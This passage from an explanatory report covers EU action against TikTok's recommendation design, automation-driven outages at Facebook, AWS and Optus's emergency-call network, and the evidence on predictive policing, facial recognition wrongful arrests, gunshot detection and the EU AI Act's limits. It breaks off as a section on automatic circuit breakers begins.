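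TikTok's own records could answer that, but its published risk assessment does not. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), a close reading of the company's 2025 assessment, notes that TikTok acknowledges the danger of repeated exposure, which it calls "Concentrated Content", but gives a single set of ratings to a broad category that also includes dangerous challenges and social comparison. TikTok rates the risk for this category as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. The assessment gives little information about which videos people received after the first.

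TikTok's main safeguard is software that avoids recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes, but the assessment doesn't specify how much repetition it allows. To support the lower rating, TikTok cites its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that the software works on videos that TikTok permits, so removal figures cannot show whether a user still receives a fifth permitted video on the same theme. She would instead measure how often, and for how long, users receive harmful sequences.

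This criticism is persuasive, and it also applies to the audits. An auditor who confirmed only that TikTok had written an assessment and put safeguards in place could pass the company without learning whether the safeguards worked. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* carries a statement TikTok gave Reuters, in which the company said that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted how the platform works, and that users have direct control over what they see. Researchers could test the claim about user control fairly easily. They could have test accounts watch videos on one theme for a week and press "not interested" on each one, then count how many still appear.

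None of these findings is final. The companies can inspect the evidence and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If it confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, notes that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would put its maximum fine at around $11 billion.

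Actual fines have been far smaller. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* (2026) counts 20 preliminary findings under the Act by early December 2026 and three companies fined: X (€120 million) and the online shops Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). The X fine dates from December 2025, before the Commission issued its first findings on addictive design. Critics consider the Commission too hesitant. It replies that its decisions must hold up in court and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake. The Commission had just closed one case against Meta after the company promised, among other things, to make illegal content easier to report. That same week, it issued a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

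## Automated control of communication networks

Before a social media feed can rank anything, the user's phone has to find and reach the company's computers. Software now does much of that work without human approval. Its failures can cut off millions of people at once, but some of their causes build up slowly.

### Finding an address and a route

The domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, translates a name such as facebook.com into the numerical address of a machine. Routing is the choice of a path to that machine through the networks in between. Networks use a standard called the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If a company withdraws its announcement for an address, other networks no longer have a route to it, even if the machine there is working.

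Operators leave several kinds of decision to software, which reroutes traffic around broken links, adds or removes capacity as demand changes, and updates configurations (the settings that control each machine). It also handles failover, moving work from equipment that seems faulty to equipment that seems healthy. A large cloud service can have hundreds of thousands of DNS records, too many for staff to edit by hand every time a machine fails. This automation presumably prevents many outages, but few public reports describe outages that were avoided.

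### Facebook's lost backbone

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp became unreachable worldwide for more than seven hours, according to ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company. Facebook's own report (Facebook, 2021) traces the outage to the company's backbone, the private network of fibre-optic cables that connects its data centres. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess available backbone capacity instead disconnected every data centre. An audit tool was supposed to block such commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through.

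A second automated system then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers withdraw their BGP announcements if they can't reach the data centres. This rule is sensible when one site loses its connection, because traffic can go to another site. But with the backbone down, every site lost its connection, so all the servers withdrew their announcements together. Trading firms' automatic pauses had a similar combined effect in the Flash Crash.

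The apps would have failed even with DNS working, because the data centres were cut off. The loss of DNS mainly hindered the repair, since it broke many of the internal tools that engineers used to investigate outages. Their out-of-band access, a separate connection kept for emergencies, was also down. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them further.

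Even then, engineers could not switch everything back on at once. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden surge could have damaged equipment or caused new crashes. Facebook says its "storm" drills, in which it takes a service or a whole region offline, helped the restart go fairly smoothly, although it had never run a drill for the loss of the entire backbone.

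The outage also had effects beyond Facebook. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that Packet Clearing House, an organisation that supports internet infrastructure, saw 40% more stray DNS traffic as devices kept requesting addresses they could not get.

When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked Facebook about the audit tool, the company declined to add to its report. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the bug was obscure or one that ordinary testing should have caught.

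### Amazon's empty address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, software in its Northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB, a database that many customers and AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to a conflict between two copies of the same program.

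A program called the Planner regularly writes a new DNS plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic for each address. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put these plans into effect. They run independently, so that the others can carry on if one fails. With invented plan numbers, the conflict went like this:

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in force and starts applying it, but runs into unusual delays.
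2. The Planner keeps writing plans, and Enactor B quickly applies plan 110 to every address.
3. A finally reaches DynamoDB's main address and overwrites plan 110 with plan 100. It does not repeat its check, which is now out of date.
4. B's clean-up routine deletes plan 100 because it is so old, which empties the address record.

Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying a newer plan, so staff had to repair the record by hand. Running three Enactors protected AWS against losing one of them, but it also allowed two of them to conflict.

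The fault began at 11.48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2.25 a.m., but clearing up the consequences took almost 12 more hours.

The system that manages AWS's physical servers keeps a short-term "lease" on each one and has to renew it regularly, which it could not do while DynamoDB was down. Once the database was back, the system tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. Suppose it could handle 100 a minute and each attempt expired after five minutes. It would clear a queue of 400, but in a queue of 10,000 most attempts would expire before their turn, and each expired attempt would add a retry to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers tried several fixes before they began slowing incoming work and restarting selected machines at 4.14 a.m.

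New servers then went into service before they had received their network settings. Automatic health checks wrongly marked working equipment as faulty, removed it from service, and restored it when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system and triggered failovers that removed more capacity. Connection errors eased only after engineers turned off automatic failover at 9.36 a.m.

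Automation caused most of this outage, which people then ended. The roles of automation and people are less clear in Facebook's outage, because the report does not specify whether a person typed the faulty command. Neither company's account mentions machine learning. Both systems followed fixed rules, which worked until a situation arose that the people who wrote them had not planned for.

### The Optus emergency-call failure

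Human procedure played a much larger part in the failure at Optus, Australia's second-largest telecoms operator. For almost 14 hours on 18 September 2025, most people who called the emergency number, Triple Zero, over one part of its network could not get through. The outage affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales.

Optus's board commissioned a review by Kerry Schott, a former director of NBN Co, Australia's national broadband company. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, has published a detailed account of her findings. Nokia, which ran much of the network under contract, was upgrading a series of firewalls. An Optus engineer decided to isolate one of them "to err on the side of caution", although staff had not done so in the six previous upgrades of that type. Isolation is safe only if someone diverts the traffic first.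 Nokia selected a procedure from 2022 that left out the diversion, and three reviewers missed this. Shortly after midnight, staff locked the gateway that carried voice calls.

Ordinary calls failed briefly and then moved to other gateways. Emergency calls did not recover this way because each one needed a new registration, and the phone had to select another gateway, operator or older technology to try. Australian phones are supposed to "camp on" to any available network when their own cannot carry an emergency call. Of 605 attempts, 84 connected by another path within Optus, 66 camped on to a rival's network and 455 never connected.

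Schott suspected that a shorter timer setting had made camping on less likely. The timer controls how long an emergency call keeps trying, and Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 after the regulator raised concerns that certain Google phones could not retry failed emergency calls. Some phones also spent time searching for 3G networks, which Australian operators had shut down in 2024. In laboratory tests, connecting often took 40 to 60 seconds, and Schott doubted that people in an emergency would wait that long in silence, according to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*.

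Alerts began within minutes, but Nokia's staff thought they were a side effect of the upgrade. Five customers later told Optus that they could not reach Triple Zero, but call-centre staff followed a script and escalated none of the reports. Optus also monitored emergency calls only as a national total. Australians made 14.6 million Triple Zero calls in 2025, so 455 failures are about 2% of the calls made nationally in 14 hours. The failures would have been a higher percentage of Optus's own calls, but presumably still far below the 75% that failed in the affected area. Optus did not test the service until an ambulance service alerted it at 1.31 p.m.

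Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) links two deaths to the unconnected calls. A later iTnews article, *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court*, gives a total of four.

People planned and approved the work, locked the gateway and dismissed the alerts. The automatic fallback built into phones and networks then failed for three-quarters of the callers. Schott blamed "a lack of care about a critical service" and poor discipline. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on an engineering blog, objects that the engineer correctly followed a procedure that three colleagues had reviewed, and that the review never explains why Nokia selected the old document. This seems right, because a reminder to be careful would leave the same document available for the next upgrade. But the post goes too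 far in claiming that none of the review's ten mistakes involved ignoring a process, since the first mistake it lists is that engineers missed planning meetings.

Automation played a larger part in Optus's previous major outage, in November 2023. According to iTnews, it happened when a safety preset in the company's routers was triggered. Davis (2024) reports in *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability* that the outage affected around 10 million customers and that 2,700 emergency calls did not get through.

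### How recovery gets harder

These outages lasted for hours partly because of choices that operators and their customers had made over several years. One was to rely on a small number of shared systems. The AWS fault was in a single region, Northern Virginia, but a defect made AWS's Redshift data service look up user groups there, so Redshift customers in other regions could not log in with certain credentials. InfoQ (2025) describes customers debating afterwards whether to spread their work across regions or leave the public cloud. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still reach those copies, though updates to and from Northern Virginia lagged. The main obstacle to keeping copies is cost, since a company pays for a second copy every month and may need it once in several years.

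Recovery tools can also depend on the network they are meant to repair. Facebook's broken tools are the clearest example, but AWS engineers also had to fix internal tools before they could go further. AWS customers couldn't open a support case for almost three hours. The support centre had moved to another region as designed, but an account system sent it invalid data that locked out legitimate users.

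The evidence that staff lose practice in manual recovery is weaker. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* reports Schott's finding that Optus lost effective control of its network operations after outsourcing critical work. AWS's engineers had no procedure for the lease backlog. People were badly prepared in both cases, but neither case shows that automation had eroded their skills.

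The 3G shutdown removed a fallback that some phones relied on. The Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026) estimates that operators blocked about 276,000 devices immediately after the shutdown, mainly because those devices could no longer call Triple Zero. After a single call failed on a different operator's network in September 2025, investigators found a configuration fault in older Samsung phones. Software updates could not fix about 49,000 of these phones. Such a fault would barely show in national statistics, so it was worth following up individual failures.

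### Staged rollout and independent access

In a staged rollout, an operator changes a small part of a network and checks the result before continuing, which limits the damage from a bad change. Facebook's command reached the whole backbone at once, so it had no such limit. Optus worked in stages, and the first 15 of its 18 firewall upgrades caused no trouble. But staff handled the sixteenth differently, so the earlier successes were no evidence that the new method was safe. The checks between stages also have to measure the right thing. After the gateway was locked, Optus's checks showed call failures rising, but nobody noticed.

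Staging would also have been unlikely to expose the AWS fault, which depended on rare timing. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It promised to limit how much capacity a failover can remove, to slow incoming work when queues grow, and to test recovery of the server-management system.

An independent access path lets engineers reach equipment when the main network is down. It needs its own connections, logins and address records, and staff need to practise using it. After Facebook lost both normal and emergency access, it said it would look for ways to rehearse a failure on that scale. It defended the tighter security at its data centres as worth a slower recovery from a rare outage, and did not promise to make them easier to enter.

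### Emergency-call duties and outage reports

Australian operators have a legal duty to carry emergency calls. Optus companies paid more than A$12 million in penalties after the 2023 outage, but this did not prevent the 2025 failure. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the telecoms regulator, has taken Optus to the Federal Court. ACMA (2026) alleges that Optus breached its duties on 1,005 occasions, each carrying a maximum penalty of A$250,000. The total could reach about A$251 million.

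Within six weeks of the outage, the Parliament of Australia also passed the *Telecommunications Legislation Amendment (Triple Zero Custodian and Emergency Calling Powers) Act 2025* (2025). The Act gave a legal basis to the Triple Zero Custodian, an office that oversees the emergency-call system, and raised civil penalties. According to ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026), the Custodian then had the regulator order Optus to provide information on how it responds to outages and tests changes beforehand. The regulator also registered an industry code on testing networks and phones for emergency calls.

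Optus restored its timer to 600 seconds. iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia* reports that it also sped up plans to take network work back from Nokia and announced 150 new staff to overhaul its procedures. By May 2026, it had more automated call testing, a team dedicated to monitoring Triple Zero calls and a direct way for customer service staff to alert that team, according to iTnews' *Singtel open to selling "meaningful minority stake" in Optus*. These changes address the missed warnings well, but a far shorter fault, lasting 76 minutes, still disrupted some emergency calls on 11 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Australia vows to bolster resilience of telco networks after Optus outage*.

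Public reports let other operators learn from an outage, but companies control much of what the reports contain. AWS has voluntarily committed to publishing a report after any failure with broad and significant effects on customers, and its October report was far more detailed than Facebook's. In Australia, operators also notify the Custodian, which logs outages and decides which to escalate.

A Senate inquiry went further in September 2026, recommending a public body to answer Triple Zero calls, reliability standards backed by penalties, and mandatory roaming, which would let customers use another network when their own failed. Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands* also reports that the senators criticised the regulator's slow reporting and weak information-gathering powers.

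Operators have since introduced voluntary roaming for natural disasters in regional areas. Information Age's *Mobile networks finally get a disaster backup* explains that each activation lasts 24 hours and covers at most 15 mobile towers in each of three areas. Operators fear that a rush of rivals' customers could overload their networks, while consumer advocates object that the companies decide when to activate it. A wider duty would remove that discretion but would not be enough by itself. In September 2025, phones could already use any network for emergency calls, but most of the calls still failed because the switch to another network was too slow or never happened.

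## Prediction and detection systems in policing and emergency response

When Optus's network failed, most emergency callers in the affected area never reached an operator. Beyond the phone network, police and ambulance services use software to forecast where crime will happen, identify faces in crowds, detect gunshots and help call-takers recognise emergencies. Mistakes can cause acute harm, such as jailing an innocent person, or gradual harm, such as sending patrols to the same streets for years.

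### How a place-based forecast works

Place-based predictive policing uses past crime records to estimate where crime is most likely to occur next. The best-known product, PredPol, grew out of a collaboration between the Los Angeles police and a local university around 2010, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. It was based on a model of earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that one burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while.

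Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the method. The software divides a city into boxes 150 metres square and estimates the rate of crime in each one:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's usual rate of crime, and the sum runs over past crimes in the box, which happened at times tᵢ. Each crime triggers θ further crimes on average, and ω sets how fast that effect fades. In an invented example, a box has a usual rate of 0.02 crimes a day, and θ and ω are both 0.1. A burglary today raises the estimate to 0.03, and after a week it falls to about 0.025. Each morning the software refits the model to the past year's records and puts the 20 highest-ranked boxes for each shift on a map for officers.

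Some of those records come from residents who report a crime. Others come from officers on patrol, who can only discover crime in the places they visit.

### Two districts with equal crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this problem with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in district A, and each black ball represents one in district B. Every day the police draw a ball at random, send their only officer to the district it represents and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

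Suppose crime is equally common in districts A and B, so that any visit has a 10% chance of finding one, but the records start with six crimes in A and four in B. The officer goes to A 60% of the time, so on average 60% of new records come from A, which seems to confirm the forecast. Ensign and colleagues show that A's share of patrols eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting counts, so the police could run this system forever without learning that the districts have equal crime. With starting counts of six and four, A ends up with more than half of the patrols about three times in four.

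If crime rates differ slightly, the result is more extreme. With a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and 11% in B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B, which has only 52% of the crime, but this can take a very long time. Starting from ten balls of each colour, B would have twice as many balls as A only after roughly 290,000 visits. The shift is faster if the crime rates differ more or the model discards old records sooner. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimates of drug use in the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, and removed 1% of the balls at random each day to imitate software that discards old records. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols were going to one district, although it had only 56.7% of the drug use.

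Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where officers go. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and both reflect true crime rates, the paper's formula gives that Oakland district about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. The danger is therefore greatest for offences that police mostly discover on their own, such as drug possession, and probably much smaller for burglary, which victims usually report. But when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's published algorithm with both reported and discovered crimes, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback.

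As a simple correction, they propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to patrols. Suppose officers make 90 visits to A and 10 to B, and find nine crimes in A and one in B. The force discards 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. This leaves an average of 0.9 from each, so the records correctly show equal crime. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the true shares, though the results were still noisy.

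A police force could apply the correction without changing the software, because only the input data changes. However, the force would need to record which crimes its officers had discovered. The method also assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime everywhere. If they search people more readily in one district, discarding records in proportion to visits will not remove the bias.

### Oakland's drug records

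In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) earlier tested PredPol's published algorithm on police data. They compared Oakland's 2010 drug arrests with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two mainly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city.

Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. To test for feedback, they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police. The gap between the algorithm's predictions for those places and its lower predictions for everywhere else kept growing.

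One objection is that people may buy, carry or sell drugs far from where they live, so a map of where users live is a poor guide to where drug crime happens. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that roughly 65% of the incidents involved possession and not dealing. That only partly answers the objection, because people also carry drugs in the street. HRDAG adds, more convincingly, that the feedback result doesn't depend on its estimates of where users live. The result does depend on the assumed 20%, and on testing drug offences with a product that police mostly used for property crime.

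The American news site The Markup (2021) later examined forecasts that PredPol had sent to police in 38 cities and found that they disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. PredPol had said its algorithm could not violate civil rights in the way some rival systems could, because it used no race data, but where neighbourhoods are segregated, an address can reveal much of the same information. Unequal targeting does not prove that the forecasts were wrong, since some neighbourhoods do have more crime. To test their accuracy, researchers would need a measure of crime that does not come from the police.

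### Accuracy and crime reduction

Mohler and colleagues ran the trial most favourable to predictive policing. In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, a crime analyst and the algorithm each drew a map of 20 boxes every day, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The maps looked the same, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 division-days between 2011 and 2013. In separate accuracy tests in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, the algorithm's boxes captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts'.

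According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, patrols that followed the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4% for every 1,000 minutes officers spent in the boxes. The effect of the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant. The experiment was well designed, but R Street Institute notes that several of its authors had a financial stake in PredPol.

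The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found much less favorable results in Plainfield, New Jersey. Its reporters examined 23,631 forecasts from 2018 by PredPol (later renamed Geolitica). Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the predicted type, place and shift. The success rate for burglary forecasts was 0.1%.

The two findings are compatible because a forecast can be twice as good as an analyst's guess and still nearly always fail. Plainfield received about 80 forecasts a day, but residents and police never recorded more than 22 crimes in a day, so even perfect software would have been wrong most of the time. The Markup could count only reported crimes and did not test an analyst's forecasts or random boxes for comparison, so its figure is weak evidence of whether the software was better than the alternatives. The figure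 does show why officers lost interest. They visited only 129 of the predicted locations during the period, and Plainfield officials called even those visits coincidental.

Accurate forecasts are useful only if police can act on them. A randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, compared forecast-based policing with the older method of patrolling places where crimes had already clustered. The National Institute of Justice reports no significant difference in property crime, and lists poor implementation and low statistical power among the possible reasons.

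*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups. In the first, officers were told at roll call about areas where crime was predicted. The second sent a dedicated marked car to those areas, the third sent a dedicated unmarked car, and the fourth carried on as usual. The marked cars reduced property crime by 31% compared with the expected count, but the other methods had no meaningful benefit. The researchers doubted that the reduction was large enough to affect crime across a whole district.

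CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* reports a 46% reduction from marked cars but rates the programme "Ineffective". One reason is that violent crime was 24% higher with marked cars than in the comparison districts, and 56% higher where officers were only told about the predicted areas at roll call. These increases could easily be due to chance, because very few violent crimes happened in the predicted areas. The trial also could not separate the effect of the forecast from that of the extra car, because the comparison districts had neither.

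There is fair evidence that visible patrols in a few high-crime places reduce property crime, but little evidence that commercial software chooses those places better than a competent analyst. R Street Institute cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies and found only six that met its strictest standard. The institute is more positive about risk terrain modelling, an open method that maps features such as vacant lots and bus stops. In Newark, New Jersey, this method linked serious assaults to vacant lots, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces. Improving lots in this way avoids the patrol loop because it doesn't add arrests to the records.

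Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, took over its customers and engineers but said it had not bought the crime prediction code.

### Lists of people

Other systems score people instead of places. From 2012, Chicago police kept a Strategic Subject List, which scored people from 0 to 500 on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. In late 2013 a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, to warn him against committing crimes. An evaluation by the research organisation RAND, reported by R Street Institute, found that people on the first version of the list were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. Chicago ended the programme in 2019.

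In Pasco County, Florida, an algorithm flagged people, including some children, as likely offenders, and sheriff's deputies visited them repeatedly, often at night. The sheriff's office settled a lawsuit in 2024, paid four residents $105,000, admitted violating constitutional rights and ended the programme permanently.

Focused deterrence also starts by identifying people at high risk of violence, but it combines a direct warning with help such as social services. A review of two dozen evaluations found that most of these programmes reduced violence. How police act on a prediction therefore seems to matter at least as much as how they make it.

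### How face matching works

Face recognition software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person usually produce similar lists. It then scores how similar two lists are. Police set a threshold, and the software reports any pair of faces that scores above it. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people police are looking for.

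Live facial recognition systems compare the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. Suppose 100,000 people pass, 10 of them wanted, and the software has a 90% hit rate and a 0.1% false-match rate. It correctly identifies 9 wanted people but also flags about 100 people who are not wanted. Only about 8% of its alerts are correct because so few of the people it checks are wanted, just as a fraud filter stops mostly legitimate payments because fraud is rare.

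If police raise the threshold so that the hit rate falls to 70% and the false-match rate to 0.001%, they get seven correct alerts and about one false alert. They miss two more wanted people and spare about 99 others from a possible stop.

Some current systems do perform at roughly that level. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* cites a 2026 trial by police in Western Australia, in which over 905,000 scans produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. Police published an error rate of 0.0009% of faces scanned, but nearly 4% of alerts were wrong, which is more relevant to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. Neither figure includes wanted people the cameras missed.

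Retrospective searches compare one image, often from a security camera, with a large database. If the database holds 10 million faces and the false-match rate is one in a million, each search will produce about ten false matches. If the offender's photograph is not in the database, every match will be false.

### Wrongful arrests

Police in Oklahoma arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021 after a facial recognition search wrongly linked her to bank fraud in Maryland, a state her lawyers say she had never visited. She spent six months in jail, and the charges did not hold up. Eurasia Review cites an American Civil Liberties Union count that, by April 2026, included her arrest among 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* also refers to over a dozen cases.

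These counts are minimums, because a suspect may never learn that police ran a face search before the arrest. Calculating an error rate from them would require knowing how many searches American police make and how many lead to arrests.

In the known cases, police could usually have caught the mistaken face recognition match with ordinary detective work. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. His lawsuit alleges that the police department's own policy allowed officers to use a match only as a lead. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes the same failure in Florida,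 where police treated possible matches as enough to justify an arrest.

A witness may not catch a false match made by facial recognition software. If detectives put the matched person in a photo line-up, the witness may choose that person because of the same resemblance that caused the false match. Phone records or proof of where the suspect was would be independent evidence.

### Error rates by group

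In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that, when software compared two photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some demographic groups as for others. The gap varied greatly between algorithms and tended to be smaller for the most accurate ones.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory more recently tested the software that police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory searched for people who were not in the test database, so any match was false. At one of the lower thresholds, the software returned a false match for 5.5% of black people, 4.0% of Asian people and 0.04% of white people. The laboratory had earlier tested a live system used by London's Metropolitan Police and found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the higher thresholds. A force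 that lowers its threshold to generate more leads may therefore produce more false matches and widen the gap between groups.

### The police case for live use

British police argue that live face recognition finds people they would otherwise miss. The Home Office says it helped locate people in cases associated with 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025. Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* reports 34 alerts and 11 arrests at Manchester's Caribbean Carnival in August 2026, where the cameras also found a missing child. In Bradford, 17 deployments since February led to 29 arrests. The system also flagged 21 people under court orders to prevent sexual harm, and officers checked whether they were complying.

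Greater Manchester Police say they have misidentified only one person in more than a million scans. That is consistent with the low error rate in Western Australia and suggests that a live system with a high threshold can be quite accurate. The arrest figures are harder to interpret, because they don't show how many arrests the same officers would have made without the cameras.

Even with a low error rate, facial recognition causes some people serious injustice. Big Brother Watch's *Man hauled to court after facial recognition mistook him for someone else* describes a roofer whom British police wrongly arrested at a live facial recognition deployment. They held him for 24 hours and took him to court before he could clear his name. Officers are supposed to review each alert, but they can miss false matches, particularly if they trust the system too much.

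Britain's data protection regulator audited five police forces' use of facial recognition and found that they mostly met their legal duties, though they complied better in live use than in retrospective searches. Greater Manchester Police, for example, had no policy for face searches of the Police National Database, although British forces made over 25,000 such searches a month. Retrospective searches appear to need more attention. They get less public debate than street cameras, but they have weaker controls and resemble the searches behind the American wrongful arrests.

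### Gunshots, weapons and emergency calls

Gunshot detectors use microphones spread across a neighbourhood. A bang reaches each microphone at a slightly different time, and the software uses the differences to calculate where the sound came from. The software also estimates whether the sound was a gunshot, and staff usually listen to a recording before police respond.

In 2021 Chicago's inspector general reviewed 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime in only 9.1% of them. The other alerts were not necessarily false, since a shooter can leave before police arrive and officers may not find a cartridge case in the dark. But officers responded to tens of thousands of alerts expecting to meet an armed person and recorded no evidence of a gun crime. The inspector general also found that some officers cited frequent alerts in an area as a reason to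 stop or search people there, which can create a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing. Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024.

Other software scans security camera footage for guns. In October 2025 a system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a teenager's bag of crisps for a gun. School security staff reviewed the image and correctly cancelled the alert, but the principal did not see the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer. Armed police then handcuffed the boy. A system that prevented anyone from escalating a cancelled alert would have protected him better than more accurate software alone.

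Emergency-call triage means deciding how urgent a call is and what help to send. In Copenhagen, researchers tested software that listened to calls and warned dispatchers of possible cardiac arrests. They randomly chose whether the dispatcher saw each warning. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests when they saw the warnings and 90.5% of 336 when they did not.

That difference was not statistically significant. By the standard calculation used earlier for error rates, reliably detecting a gain of that size would take about 1,700 cardiac arrests in each group, so the trial could not rule out a useful benefit. The dispatchers were already good at the task, so the software had little room to improve on them. Too many false warnings could also do harm by distracting a dispatcher from a caller who needs something else.

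### What the law allows in late 2026

The EU AI Act bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Chicago's list would probably have been illegal under this rule because it scored people whom nobody had connected with a particular offence. The ban probably would not have applied to PredPol's maps, which ranked places.

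Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* reports that in June 2026 Amnesty International called for a wider ban, covering risk profiling in policing, migration and welfare. Amnesty argues that no profiling algorithm can be objective, because data about people reflect existing discrimination. That is a good reason to distrust arrest records, but a ban that broad could also apply to programmes like focused deterrence if they used software to identify the people they help.

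The AI Act also prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places, except when strictly necessary to:

- find missing people or victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locate or identify suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

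The country must first pass a law that allows such use. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency police can start immediately and apply within 24 hours. Several offences behind the Manchester arrests, including fraud and ordinary theft, are not on the Act's list, so police in the EU could not set up cameras to find people wanted only for those.

Retrospective searches are legal but high-risk, so most of the duties for them do not apply until December 2027. Police will then generally need approval within 48 hours of a search. They will not need it when first identifying a possible suspect from facts linked to the crime, which is the stage at which the American wrongful arrests began. The Act does forbid police from making a decision that harms someone legally based on a match alone.

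Outside the EU, rules vary from place to place. In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Detroit agreed in a 2024 settlement that its police would need independent evidence beyond a face match before seeking an arrest warrant. In Western Australia, a live alert alone is not grounds for arrest. Big Brother Watch wants British police to stop using live face recognition until the government passes legislation to regulate it.

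In November 2026 the judge refused to dismiss Osorio's case. He held that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective could not claim immunity at this stage. He did not decide whether the detective is liable. Other American courts do not have to follow the ruling, so a suspect's protection still depends heavily on local rules and on whether officers obey them.

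## Automatic limits and shutdown

Software applies automatic limits, so they do not depend on people obeying them, as a police policy on face matches does. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. A kill switch stops a system's actions at once, either automatically or on a person's command.

Every circuit breaker has a measured quantity, a threshold, an action and a rule for restarting. In a household fuse box, the quantity is electric current, the threshold might be 16 amps, the action is to cut the power, and someone restores the power by flipping a switch. American stock exchanges have had market-wide breakers since 1988 and have revised all four parts after seeing how the breakers worked, which makes securities markets the best-tested case.

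### Price bands for single shares

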